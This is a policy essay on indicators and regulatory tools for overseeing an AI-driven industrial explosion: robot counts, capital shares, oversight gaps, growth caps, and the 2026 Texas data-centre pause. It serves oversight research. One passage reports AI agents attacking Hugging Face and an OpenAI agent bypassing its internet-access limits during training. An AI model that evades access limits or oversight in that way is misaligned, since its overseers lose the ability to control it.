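A good warning sign changes while people can still act, is reported faster than the economy changes, and is hard for firms to fake. Few measures meet all three conditions. The unemployment rate might barely move while software takes over a company's purchasing and planning. Detailed input-output tables could show industries selling more to one another and less to households, but only years later. A firm can easily report that a manager approves every order when she never reads them, but it would struggle to hide a new factory's power use from its electricity supplier.

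Early signs also tend to be less certain than late ones. Companies sometimes announce factories they never build. The output of a finished factory is easy to confirm, but by then it is too late to decide whether anyone should build it.

The table lists some candidate warning signs. Several values come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), an online scorecard that compares economic data with their historical range. "Not set" means that whoever proposed the indicator gave no level at which to worry.

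| Group | Indicator | Who could collect it, and how often | Latest value | Worrying level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Time for factory robots to double | IFR, yearly | About 8 years | Not set, but Forethought forecasts about 1 year |
| Growth | Growth in electricity generation | Energy statisticians, monthly | Slightly above its historical average | Top 5% of its expected range |
| Independence | Capital's share of income | National statisticians, quarterly | Already in the top 5% | Top 5%, rising towards 100% |
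| Independence | Capital's share along a whole supply chain | Economists, yearly | Flat, below its peak earlier this century | Near 100% |
| Independence | Share of sales made to other automated firms | Tax authorities, monthly | No figures | Not set |
| Independence | Actions AI may take without approval | Firms, whenever the rules change | No industry-wide figures | Not set |
| Checking | Human comments per 1,000 lines of code | Outside researchers, quarterly | 36% to 46% of the early 2024 level | Not set |
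| Checking | Share of incidents that outsiders report first | Regulators, monthly | 57% of one security firm's cases in 2024 | Not set |
| Reversibility | Time and cost of a shutdown | Regulators, through drills | No figures | Not set |

### Growth

The number of factory robots grew by 9% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in about eight years. The International Federation of Robotics normally publishes its count in September for the end of the previous year, so the figure is about nine months old when it appears. If the number of robots were doubling every year, there would already be 68% more of them than the report showed.

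New robot installations would give an earlier sign than the total number of robots. If installations doubled in a single year from the 655,000 that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expects for 2026, the total would rise by only about a quarter.

Orders for machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, would rise even earlier, because factories order machines months before using them. Japan's machine tool builders publish their combined orders about ten days after each month ends. Electricity output expands slowly in Binder's model, so turbine orders or applications to connect large sites to the grid should rise well before output does.

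The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 American indicators of "transformation", meaning explosive growth driven by AI. For each one, its researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate the range of values that would be likely if the trend had flattened in 2010. They compare the latest year's average with that range. A value in the top 20% counts as mild evidence of transformation and one in the top 5% as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026 they rated six indicators neutral, four mild and two strong, and saw no decisive evidence overall. Growth in output and productivity was neutral. Real interest rates were mild evidence. High rates can be a sign of transformation because people who expect to be much richer soon need a higher return to save.

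The economist William Nordhaus proposed six indicators in 2021, and the lab kept three of them. It dropped capital per dollar of output because nobody could say which way the ratio should move. The ratio might rise while firms were installing machines that did not yet produce much, then fall once the machines made more machines. Since either a rise or a fall could be a bad sign, the ratio would be hard to use as a warning.

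### Independence from people

A sector that no longer needs workers would pay hardly any wages, but one firm's accounts can't show this because its suppliers may still employ many people. The lab therefore follows each dollar down the supply chain. Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker spends $50 on steel, pays $30 in wages and keeps $20 for its owners. The steelmaker buys nothing, pays $20 in wages and keeps $30 for its owners. Owners receive 40% of the value the robot maker adds, but 50% of the value added along the whole chain. If this whole-chain share reached 100%, the chain could reproduce itself without paid labour. In electronics manufacturing, the share is flat or falling slightly.

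But profits can also rise without automation. If the steelmaker doubled its price and the robot maker passed the increase on, the owners' share would rise from 50% to 67% even though everyone was doing the same work.

Even the ordinary measure of labour's share depends on how it is defined. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports a long-run fall of 19% in the United States, whereas the figure cited earlier was about 60% for over a century. Officials would have to choose one series in advance, because otherwise they could always find one that supported their position.

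Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. Outside the economy, they suggest tracking how much widely read material AI produces, and how complex legislation becomes, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects such measures. Kulveit and colleagues caution that people often lack an outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves them.

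Sales between automated firms would be the most direct sign of Critch's production web. Since 2019, Italy has required most firms to invoice one another through a state system, so its tax authority could calculate each month how much one group of firms sold to another. The authority would first need a list of automated firms, and the invoices would not show deliveries inside a single company.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a "permission list" of the actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none. A steelmaker could keep a similar list. Its AI might be allowed to buy up to $50,000 of ore without approval but need a manager's signature to order a new furnace. If the ore limit rose to $5 million over two years, a regulator would know that the firm had given up a good deal of control. But the list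 would not show whether the manager ever refused a request.

### Checking

Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a company's AI research needs and the oversight it gets. One of their 14 measures tracks the gap directly, as the share of AI-generated work that has defects at each level of checking. No single measure is perfect, so they suggest reading several together, for example to see whether AI is taking part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work.

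*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that in open-source projects, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of their earlier level where there was no trace of AI, and to 36% where there was. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, across nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the comment rate covers only code that people reviewed.

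Catalini and colleagues call the part of AI's work that people have the resources to check the "verifiable share". One proxy is the share of code changes reviewed by a person, which fell from 89% to 68% at the software company described earlier. This proxy is crude because people can review a change without understanding it.

The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing human reviewers much as airports test their screeners, by sending them decisions they ought to reject. It also argues that figures on AI use don't distinguish use that gives people more power from use that takes it away. In the comments, a researcher replied that such tests would mostly catch failures somebody had thought of, and would miss organisations whose staff spot a problem but keep quiet because they fear liability.

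Inspection backlogs are simpler to measure. The AFL-CIO, an American union federation, has estimated that federal safety inspectors would need more than 180 years to visit every workplace they oversee once. If the number of workplaces doubled and the number of inspectors stayed the same, the estimate would double too.

Regulators could also count how often a firm learns of its own failures from somebody else. The security company Mandiant reported that in 57% of the break-ins it investigated in 2024, the victim first heard from outside, sometimes from the attackers. There are too few AI incidents for a percentage to mean much. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, but OpenAI found the Medicare break-in before the Australian government did. A rising share would be a bad sign, though a firm could lower its share by persuading outsiders to keep quiet.

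### Reversibility

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* separates how much influence people have at a given time from the estimated chance that they will lose it permanently. The indicators discussed so far mostly measure current influence. The time and cost of a shutdown are better indicators of whether people could regain influence they had lost.

One useful number is how long a country could manage without its automated producers:

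days of cover = S/(1 − r)

If AI-run suppliers of a necessity stopped producing it, a country's stock would last S/(1 − r) days, where S is the stock measured in days of normal use and r is the share of normal use that other producers could still supply. With 30 days of food in store and other farms able to supply 80% of what people eat, the food would last 150 days. If competition closed most of those farms and r fell to 10%, the same stores would last about 33 days. An official who counted only the food in the warehouses would miss this change.

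Governments already do something like this for oil. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports, and they report their stocks monthly. None of the AI indicators in the table has a level set in advance that governments must meet.

Testing one organisation at a time could make an economy look safer than it is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of many local decisions to delegate, each often sensible. A hospital, a water company and a supermarket chain might each pass a drill for losing their AI systems by calling in the same 40 engineers. If all three lost those systems in the same week, the engineers could help only one of them.

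### Numerical triggers in an invented warehouse region

Liu, the robotics researcher who wrote about governance lag, is unusual in giving exact numbers. In his warehouse example, either of two conditions would start a review:

- Within a year, machine hours rise by more than 20% and worker hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%.
- One control platform holds more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market.

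Liu calls these thresholds "illustrative rather than empirically validated". The table applies the condition on hours to an invented region with four warehouses, one of which opened during the year and has no staff.

| Warehouse | Machine hours | Worker hours on the same tasks | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockside | 100,000 to 130,000 (+30%) | 80,000 to 68,000 (−15%) | Yes |
| Hillside | 50,000 to 59,000 (+18%) | 60,000 to 55,200 (−8%) | No |
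| Mill Lane | 2,000 to 2,600 (+30%) | 8,000 to 7,000 (−12.5%) | Yes |
| Newgate (unstaffed) | 0 to 90,000 | 0 to 0 | No |
| Whole region | 152,000 to 281,600 (+85%) | 148,000 to 130,200 (−12%) | Yes |

Dockside is the kind of case Liu has in mind. Mill Lane is a false alarm, since a few extra machine hours and one part-time worker's departure are enough to start a review. Liu would scale the duties to the size of the deployment, which should exempt Mill Lane. Hillside avoids a review, but at the same pace for four years, its machine hours would nearly double and its worker hours would fall by 28%.

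Newgate is the most worrying case, and the condition that worker hours must fall can't apply to it because it never had workers. If Newgate's owner opened three more unstaffed warehouses the next year and the others stayed the same, the region's machine hours would rise by another 96%. Worker hours wouldn't fall, so there would be no review in the year of fastest growth. A separate limit based only on machine hours would fix this.

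The condition on platforms depends on how many suppliers there are. Suppose Dockside uses one platform and the other three warehouses share another, and machine hours stand in for capacity. Dockside's platform had 66% of machine hours before the year and 46% after it, while the other platform went from 34% to 54%. With only two suppliers, one nearly always holds more than half, so the region would be under permanent review. The authorities could end the review by enlarging the region to include a third supplier's customers.

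If machine hours were doubling every year, they would pass the 20% mark after about three months, but an official comparing annual totals would not find out for at least another nine months. Until firms report regularly, Liu recommends that governments watch rougher signs such as spending on automation, announced projects and redundancy notices.

### False alarms and late signs

An ordinary boom can look like the start of an industrial explosion. Japanese machine-tool orders more than doubled in 2010, but only because they had fallen by about two-thirds the year before, during the financial crisis. Developers also apply for far more grid connections than they use. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 13% of the American generating capacity proposed between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024.

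A long list of indicators will produce some alarms by chance. If the lab's 12 indicators were independent and nothing unusual were happening, there would be a 46% chance that at least one fell in the top 5% (1 − 0.95^12). The lab rated six indicators mild or strong, which is more than chance would usually produce. But it deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, and the two indicators it rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, were simply continuing to rise. Their rise is consistent with growing automation, but it began long before companies had AI agents.

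Jobs data are just as hard to interpret. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks monthly employment at 25,000 firms using payroll records. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The lab's own research finds that this pattern remains after adjusting for remote work and interest rates. The lab also cites one study that attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work and another that finds some of the trends may predate ChatGPT.

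The same data could also miss an automated economy entirely. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers include only firms that were in the payroll sample for all five years, so a new automated firm would not appear even if it had employees.

The lab's scorecard would probably give a late warning because the lab chose direct measures of economic effects over more speculative early signs. It also averages over a year, so its figures describe the economy about six months earlier. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* adds that GDP, productivity and company profits could all look healthy during a rapid transition even if households were struggling.

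The paper also states what would count against its own fears, which few warning systems do. Its scenario of a crisis in consumer demand would look much less likely if four things happened by 2028:

- Wages in jobs exposed to AI grow at least as fast as average wages.
- New kinds of work appear as quickly as in past waves of automation.
- Falling prices more than make up for lower pay.
- Defaults on loans and mortgages don't rise in the industries most exposed to AI.

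But all four could happen while oversight of automated factories failed, so they offer reassurance about household incomes only.

### Gaming, and thresholds that oblige nobody to act

Once a number can trigger a review, firms have a reason to manipulate it. Dockside could avoid a review by recording 4,000 hours of other work as moving goods, which would limit the fall in worker hours to 10%. An AI laboratory could raise its comment rate by having reviewers add a line to every change. Liu suggests using records that auditors can check, having outsiders verify them, and revising the thresholds regularly. A regulator could also compare Dockside's timesheets with evidence that is harder to alter, such as its electricity meter readings and the number of lorries at its gate.

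An accurate threshold can also have no effect. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic, for example, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, neither company has proposed a level at which such figures would trigger limits. The paper cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom explained the difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people.

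Crossing one of Liu's thresholds triggers measures such as advance notice to workers, retraining partly paid for by the firm, and a faster competition review. But he doesn't intend these measures to block automation, so the region's warehouses could keep doubling during the review.

Comprehension audits, which are still a proposal, would tie a measurement more closely to a decision. An auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until they could. The audit would measure understanding directly, so nobody would have to guess how many comments per 1,000 lines are enough. It would also be hard to fake if the auditor chose the topic. The auditors would need to be independent of the company whose releases they could pause.

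## Proposals to license, cap or slow automated expansion

Warning signs are useful only if somebody can slow the firms down. Governments already slow other activities with licences, quotas, taxes and waiting periods, but few proposals would use these tools on industrial growth. Liu's thresholds lead to reviews and retraining, but the robots keep working. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-up but doesn't suggest a particular rule.

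The more detailed plans would slow AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth during the slowdown as "roughly doubling every year", presumably meaning that the economy itself doubles. Regulators could therefore still have an industrial explosion to oversee even if the plan succeeded.

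### The speed limit that oversight implies

The earlier formula for unseen growth, 2^(L/T), also implies a speed limit. With an oversight lag of L, keeping that factor at or below some tolerable value g requires a doubling time of

T ≥ L / log₂(g)

With a lag of six months and a tolerance of 10%, g is 1.1 and log₂(1.1) is about 0.1375. The doubling time must then be at least 0.5/0.1375, or about 3.6 years, so growth can be at most 21% a year. The table gives the shortest safe doubling time for other lags and tolerances.

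| Oversight lag | 1% unseen growth | 10% unseen growth | 50% unseen growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.8 years | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| Six months | 35 years | 3.6 years | 10 months |
| Two years | 139 years | 14.5 years | 3.4 years |

An economy that doubled every year would exceed the limit in six of the nine cases. Nobody knows the right value of g, and it probably differs between industries. An official counting warehouses could tolerate much more unseen growth than one responsible for chemical plants.

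Halving the lag halves the shortest safe doubling time. Lawmakers could therefore let a group of firms expand faster once its records reach the regulator in days instead of months. This would give the firms a reason to make themselves easy to oversee, which a fixed cap would not. However, a limit based on this formula covers only size.

A limit of 21% would be loose today. About 5 million industrial robots were at work at the end of 2025, so the limit would have allowed more than a million extra in 2026, when the IFR expected only 655,000 installations. A government could pass such a limit now without reducing the robot industry's total sales.

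A six-month pause in factory expansion would give the official time to update the outdated list. But if the number of factories then goes back to doubling every year, six months later there will again be 41% more factories than the list shows. A pause helps only if people use it to shorten the lag or write better rules.

### Seven ways to slow a group of automated firms

| Instrument | Who decides | What they measure | What happens at the limit | Easiest way round it |
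|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for firms or factories | A licensing agency | Sites under one owner | No new site without approval | Splitting into small firms |
| Limit on computing power | Governments, perhaps by treaty | Chips, or calculations per job | Sellers withhold chips, or the job stops | More efficient AI, smuggled chips |
| Limit on power connections or land | Grid operators, planners | Megawatts or hectares | The site waits | Private power plants, other regions |
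| Robot quota | An industry ministry | Robots made or imported | Sales stop | Fewer but more capable robots |
| Tax on automated production | Legislators | Output, profits or machines | Expansion costs more | Booking profits abroad |
| Automatic halt | Whoever writes the rule in advance | Recent growth | New building stops until a review | Building early |
| Human approval | A named person | Size of the decision | The decision waits | Many small decisions |

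Licensing could turn compounding growth into linear growth. If an agency can inspect and approve 50 new factories a year, a sector that starts with 100 will have 300 after four years. If the sector doubled every year instead, it would have 1,600. The agency would face strong pressure to approve factories without looking closely, the way reviewers approved code at the software company described earlier.

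Defining a self-expanding factory would also be hard. In Binder's economy, one plant makes steel, another makes machine tools and a third makes robots, so only the group as a whole reproduces. A licence would have to cover all the companies under common ownership, and separate owners could still form such a group by trading with one another, as they do in Critch's production web. Delaware's trial scheme licenses individual AI-run companies but sets no limit on their size.

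The AI industry might offer to run the licensing itself. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of federal law under SEC supervision.

The most developed proposals would limit computing power, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs inside data centres. These limits would apply to AI research. A limit on chips for industry would weaken as software improved. On Binder's assumptions, 20 million robots need about 5.4 million AI chips. If the AI became ten times more efficient, the same chips could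 run 200 million robots, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit.

Manufacturers can often get round a quota on the number of units they sell. In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, and its carmakers responded by shipping larger, better-equipped models and building factories in America. A quota on robots would similarly favour bigger and faster ones. Makers could also argue that a self-driving excavator isn't a robot. Liu points out that no widely adopted public framework yet tracks where AI-driven robots work and what they do, so a quota on their use would need a new reporting system.

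A tax would have to be very high to hold growth to a set pace. In the one-product economy described earlier, output doubles every 0.9 years if everything is reinvested. To lengthen the doubling time to 3.6 years, the share of output after materials that goes into equipment would have to fall to about 32%. If owners wanted to reinvest as much as possible, the tax would have to take the other 68%, and the government would have to spend it on people instead of lending it to factories. Actual robot taxes have been much milder. South Korea's 2017 tax was a reduction in a tax break for buying automated equipment.

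American stock exchanges already halt trading automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. A similar rule for industry could stop new building by a group whose electricity use had grown by more than 10% in six months, or about 21% a year. Existing plants would keep running, since a furnace can't be shut down safely without warning. Measuring over a single month would cause false alarms, because the same growth rate is only 1.6% a month, and weather alone can raise electricity use by more than that.

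People who see a halt coming may rush to act before it. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading when prices fell far enough, and traders hurried to sell as prices neared that point. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the rule. Industrial firms might likewise order extra machines just before a limit on expansion took effect.

Human approval for large decisions is the easiest rule to write, but perhaps also the easiest to evade. An AI buyer that needs a signature above $50,000 could split a $5 million ore purchase into 100 orders. US law faces a similar problem with cash. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. Waiting periods may be more robust than signatures, because nobody can rush them. Companies planning mergers above roughly $130 million must notify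 the US authorities and normally wait 30 days. The same rule could apply to an automated group planning a large plant, though the wait would help only if somebody read the notice.

### The Texas pause on data centres

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the state's main grid, before any more could go ahead. By August, developers had asked to connect projects needing 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. Much of that demand was speculative, and the head of the state's utility commission had said in June that many of the projects would never arrive.

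*Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) reports that the order did not affect existing sites or projects outside the main grid. ERCOT, the grid's operator, checked the eligibility of projects of 75 megawatts or more and collected information on the community impact of those above 25 megawatts. The law firm Pillsbury reports that on 20 August the commission let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit. In the firm's view, Texas had demanded better proof that projects were real but had not halted development.

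Developers could also avoid the grid. Chevron plans a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant to supply Microsoft directly, and the freeze didn't delay it because it needs no grid connection, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Abbott needed a different measure to cover such plants, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects, with no fixed end date (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*).

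Some permits still went through, apparently because the agency had overlooked its own automated electronic filing system. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that after campaigners pointed this out in October, the agency suspended those permits and shut down the system. Applicants then had to send in paper forms for staff to review.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer moratorium. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit report was due. In the next few days it approved 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants, and another 6 to 10 gigawatts could follow before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, according to Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Satellite images showed that SpaceX had begun installing turbines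 before it had its permit. Another developer was putting up all ten buildings of a campus for OpenAI with permits for less than half the power the campus needed.

By 3 December, 95% of the projects in Texas's audit had answered a survey of more than 250 questions, giving the state data on water use that it had struggled to collect before. However, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six of more than 400 projects were willing to publish their own answers, so residents would mostly see totals.

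It is unclear how much construction the permit halt delayed. The halt lasted eight weeks, and the audit was due to take just over four months from order to report. An economy that doubled every year would grow by about 26% in four months, so a regulator that needed that long for each audit could not keep up.

Texas also has a more lasting rule, a 2025 state law that requires large new electricity users to disclose duplicate connection requests, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. Because users must accept these terms to connect, officials have the power to cut off a site before anyone depends on it. The law doesn't cover plants that never connect to the grid.

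### Moratoria elsewhere

Other data-centre moratoria have also moved some growth or changed its form. Singapore paused approvals from 2019 until early 2022, and many developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. When grid connections near Dublin became almost impossible to get, some developers planned to generate their own electricity from gas. Amsterdam's one-year pause ended in 2020 with limits on where developers could build and how much capacity they could add by 2030, which are closer to a lasting cap than to a pause.

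Local governments have less power. Kern reports that Hill County, Texas, passed a moratorium and then reversed it after a developer threatened a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. A judge who leads another county said that counties can't impose a moratorium without the state's permission.

Most data center moratoria respond to worries about electricity, water and noise. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national one, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI, which is much closer to the argument about oversight. Even a national moratorium would not stop ordinary factories from expanding.

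### Pauses inside the AI laboratories

AI companies have also paused some of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August 2026. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training, and the company announced a broader pause on work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

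On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the pace at which they improve AI so that risk prevention has "time to keep up". He expected progress to "still seem fast" and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and finally governments would try to reach a worldwide agreement.

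He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Critch's directors face the same problem with antitrust law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan. Elon Musk also supported it but doubted that research would slow, though he thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A developer could still use a withheld model to build the next one.

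Anthropic's lobbying made some observers doubt its intentions. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that the company had shared privately with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden several kinds of state AI law, let companies pay the evaluators who check them, and set a very high bar for blocking a dangerous model. Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. In a November follow-up to his essay, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi describes these principles as a minimum that laws should meet, but still thinks Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing to superintelligence while trying to raise them.

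None of these pauses stopped a factory, a mine or a building site. They could still delay an industrial explosion by delaying the AI it depends on, which would give governments more time to write rules for factories.

### Rival countries and hidden factories

If one region kept to the limit of one doubling every 3.6 years and an equally large neighbour doubled every year, the neighbour would be producing more than seven times as much after four years. Binder adds that a two-year head start "means four times the production", including weapons. A government might accept slower growth in consumer goods but still reject the limit if keeping to it risked losing a war.

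The United States and China have both shown little interest in slowing AI down. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest, and describes faster innovation and deregulation as the route to American dominance. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

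Supporters of a slowdown reply that rivals could agree to one if each could check on the other. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Buteau lists tools that such an agreement might use, including chip tracking, data-centre monitoring and audit rights. The plan would also help more countries and companies catch up with the leaders, so that no state could gain a sudden, decisive lead by breaking the agreement. One weakness is that a small laboratory might learn to build powerful AI with far fewer chips.

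Small hidden industries would take years to become dangerous. A secret automated sector that started at 1% of the size of a country's legal one and doubled every year would need about nine years to catch up if the legal sector grew by 21% a year. Starting at 10%, it would need between four and five. Inspectors would have several chances to find it, and the power plants and mines it needed would get harder to hide. Governments could probably find a secret steelworks if Thomas's company could spot unpermitted turbines from space.

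Open cheating would be harder to deal with. If one country left the agreement and let its whole sector double every year, it would have 2.7 times the output of an equal partner after two years. The partner would notice at once but could catch up only by abandoning the limit too. An agreement would therefore need a penalty that worked within months, such as cutting off supplies of chips, though this would not disable the chips a country already had.

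### Who loses from a slower economy

Slower growth would delay benefits. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so an economy doubling every year would need just over three years, and one doubling every 3.6 years would need about twelve. The extra nine years would be a serious hardship for people without clean water or good hospitals.

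The limit would still allow growth about twice as fast as China's during its long boom. Comparing this growth with an economy that doubles every year exaggerates the loss, because an economy that reinvested everything to grow that fast would have little left for hospitals. Exempting the construction of homes and hospitals would reduce the loss further, provided firms couldn't pass off factories as homes. The loss may be worth accepting if fast growth carries a substantial risk that people permanently lose control of the economy, but not if that risk is tiny.

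A cap could also protect firms that are already large. If each firm could grow by at most 21% a year, a group with 1,000 factories could add 210 in a year and a newcomer with ten could add two. Exempting small firms would help newcomers but encourage big groups to split into small ones. Auctioning a fixed number of permits for the whole industry would let newcomers bid, though the richest firms would probably win most of them. Texas's pause gave a similar advantage to developers that already had permits for on-site gas plants, and Pillsbury expected well-funded projects to benefit from the audit.

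Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could also let a government slow every company except one it favoured. Publishing the limit and the measurements behind it would make such favouritism harder, but companies often resist publication, as they did in Texas.

### What a cap would need

For a cap on automated expansion to hold, at least five things would have to be true:

- The firms need something they can't make for themselves, such as advanced chips, and a few suppliers control it.
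- Officials can measure growth faster than it happens, including at sites that generate their own power.
- The rule covers a whole group of firms, however its owners divide it up.
- Every country that could host the expansion either joins or can't get the scarce input.
- Voters and governments keep supporting the rule when breaking it becomes very profitable.

Texas only partly met the first condition, because developers could replace grid power with gas but still needed air permits. It made progress on the second, although its survey took months. It failed the last when the agency resumed reviews within two weeks of an election. Chips currently come closest to meeting the first condition, but that restraint would disappear if an automated sector could make its own.

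The fifth condition is easiest to meet before the industry exists. A limit on robot numbers would cost manufacturers very little today, so few would spend much fighting it. Once a group of automated firms was doubling its capacity every year, each year of delay would deprive it of as much new capacity as it had built in its whole history, and it would have the money to lobby against the limit.
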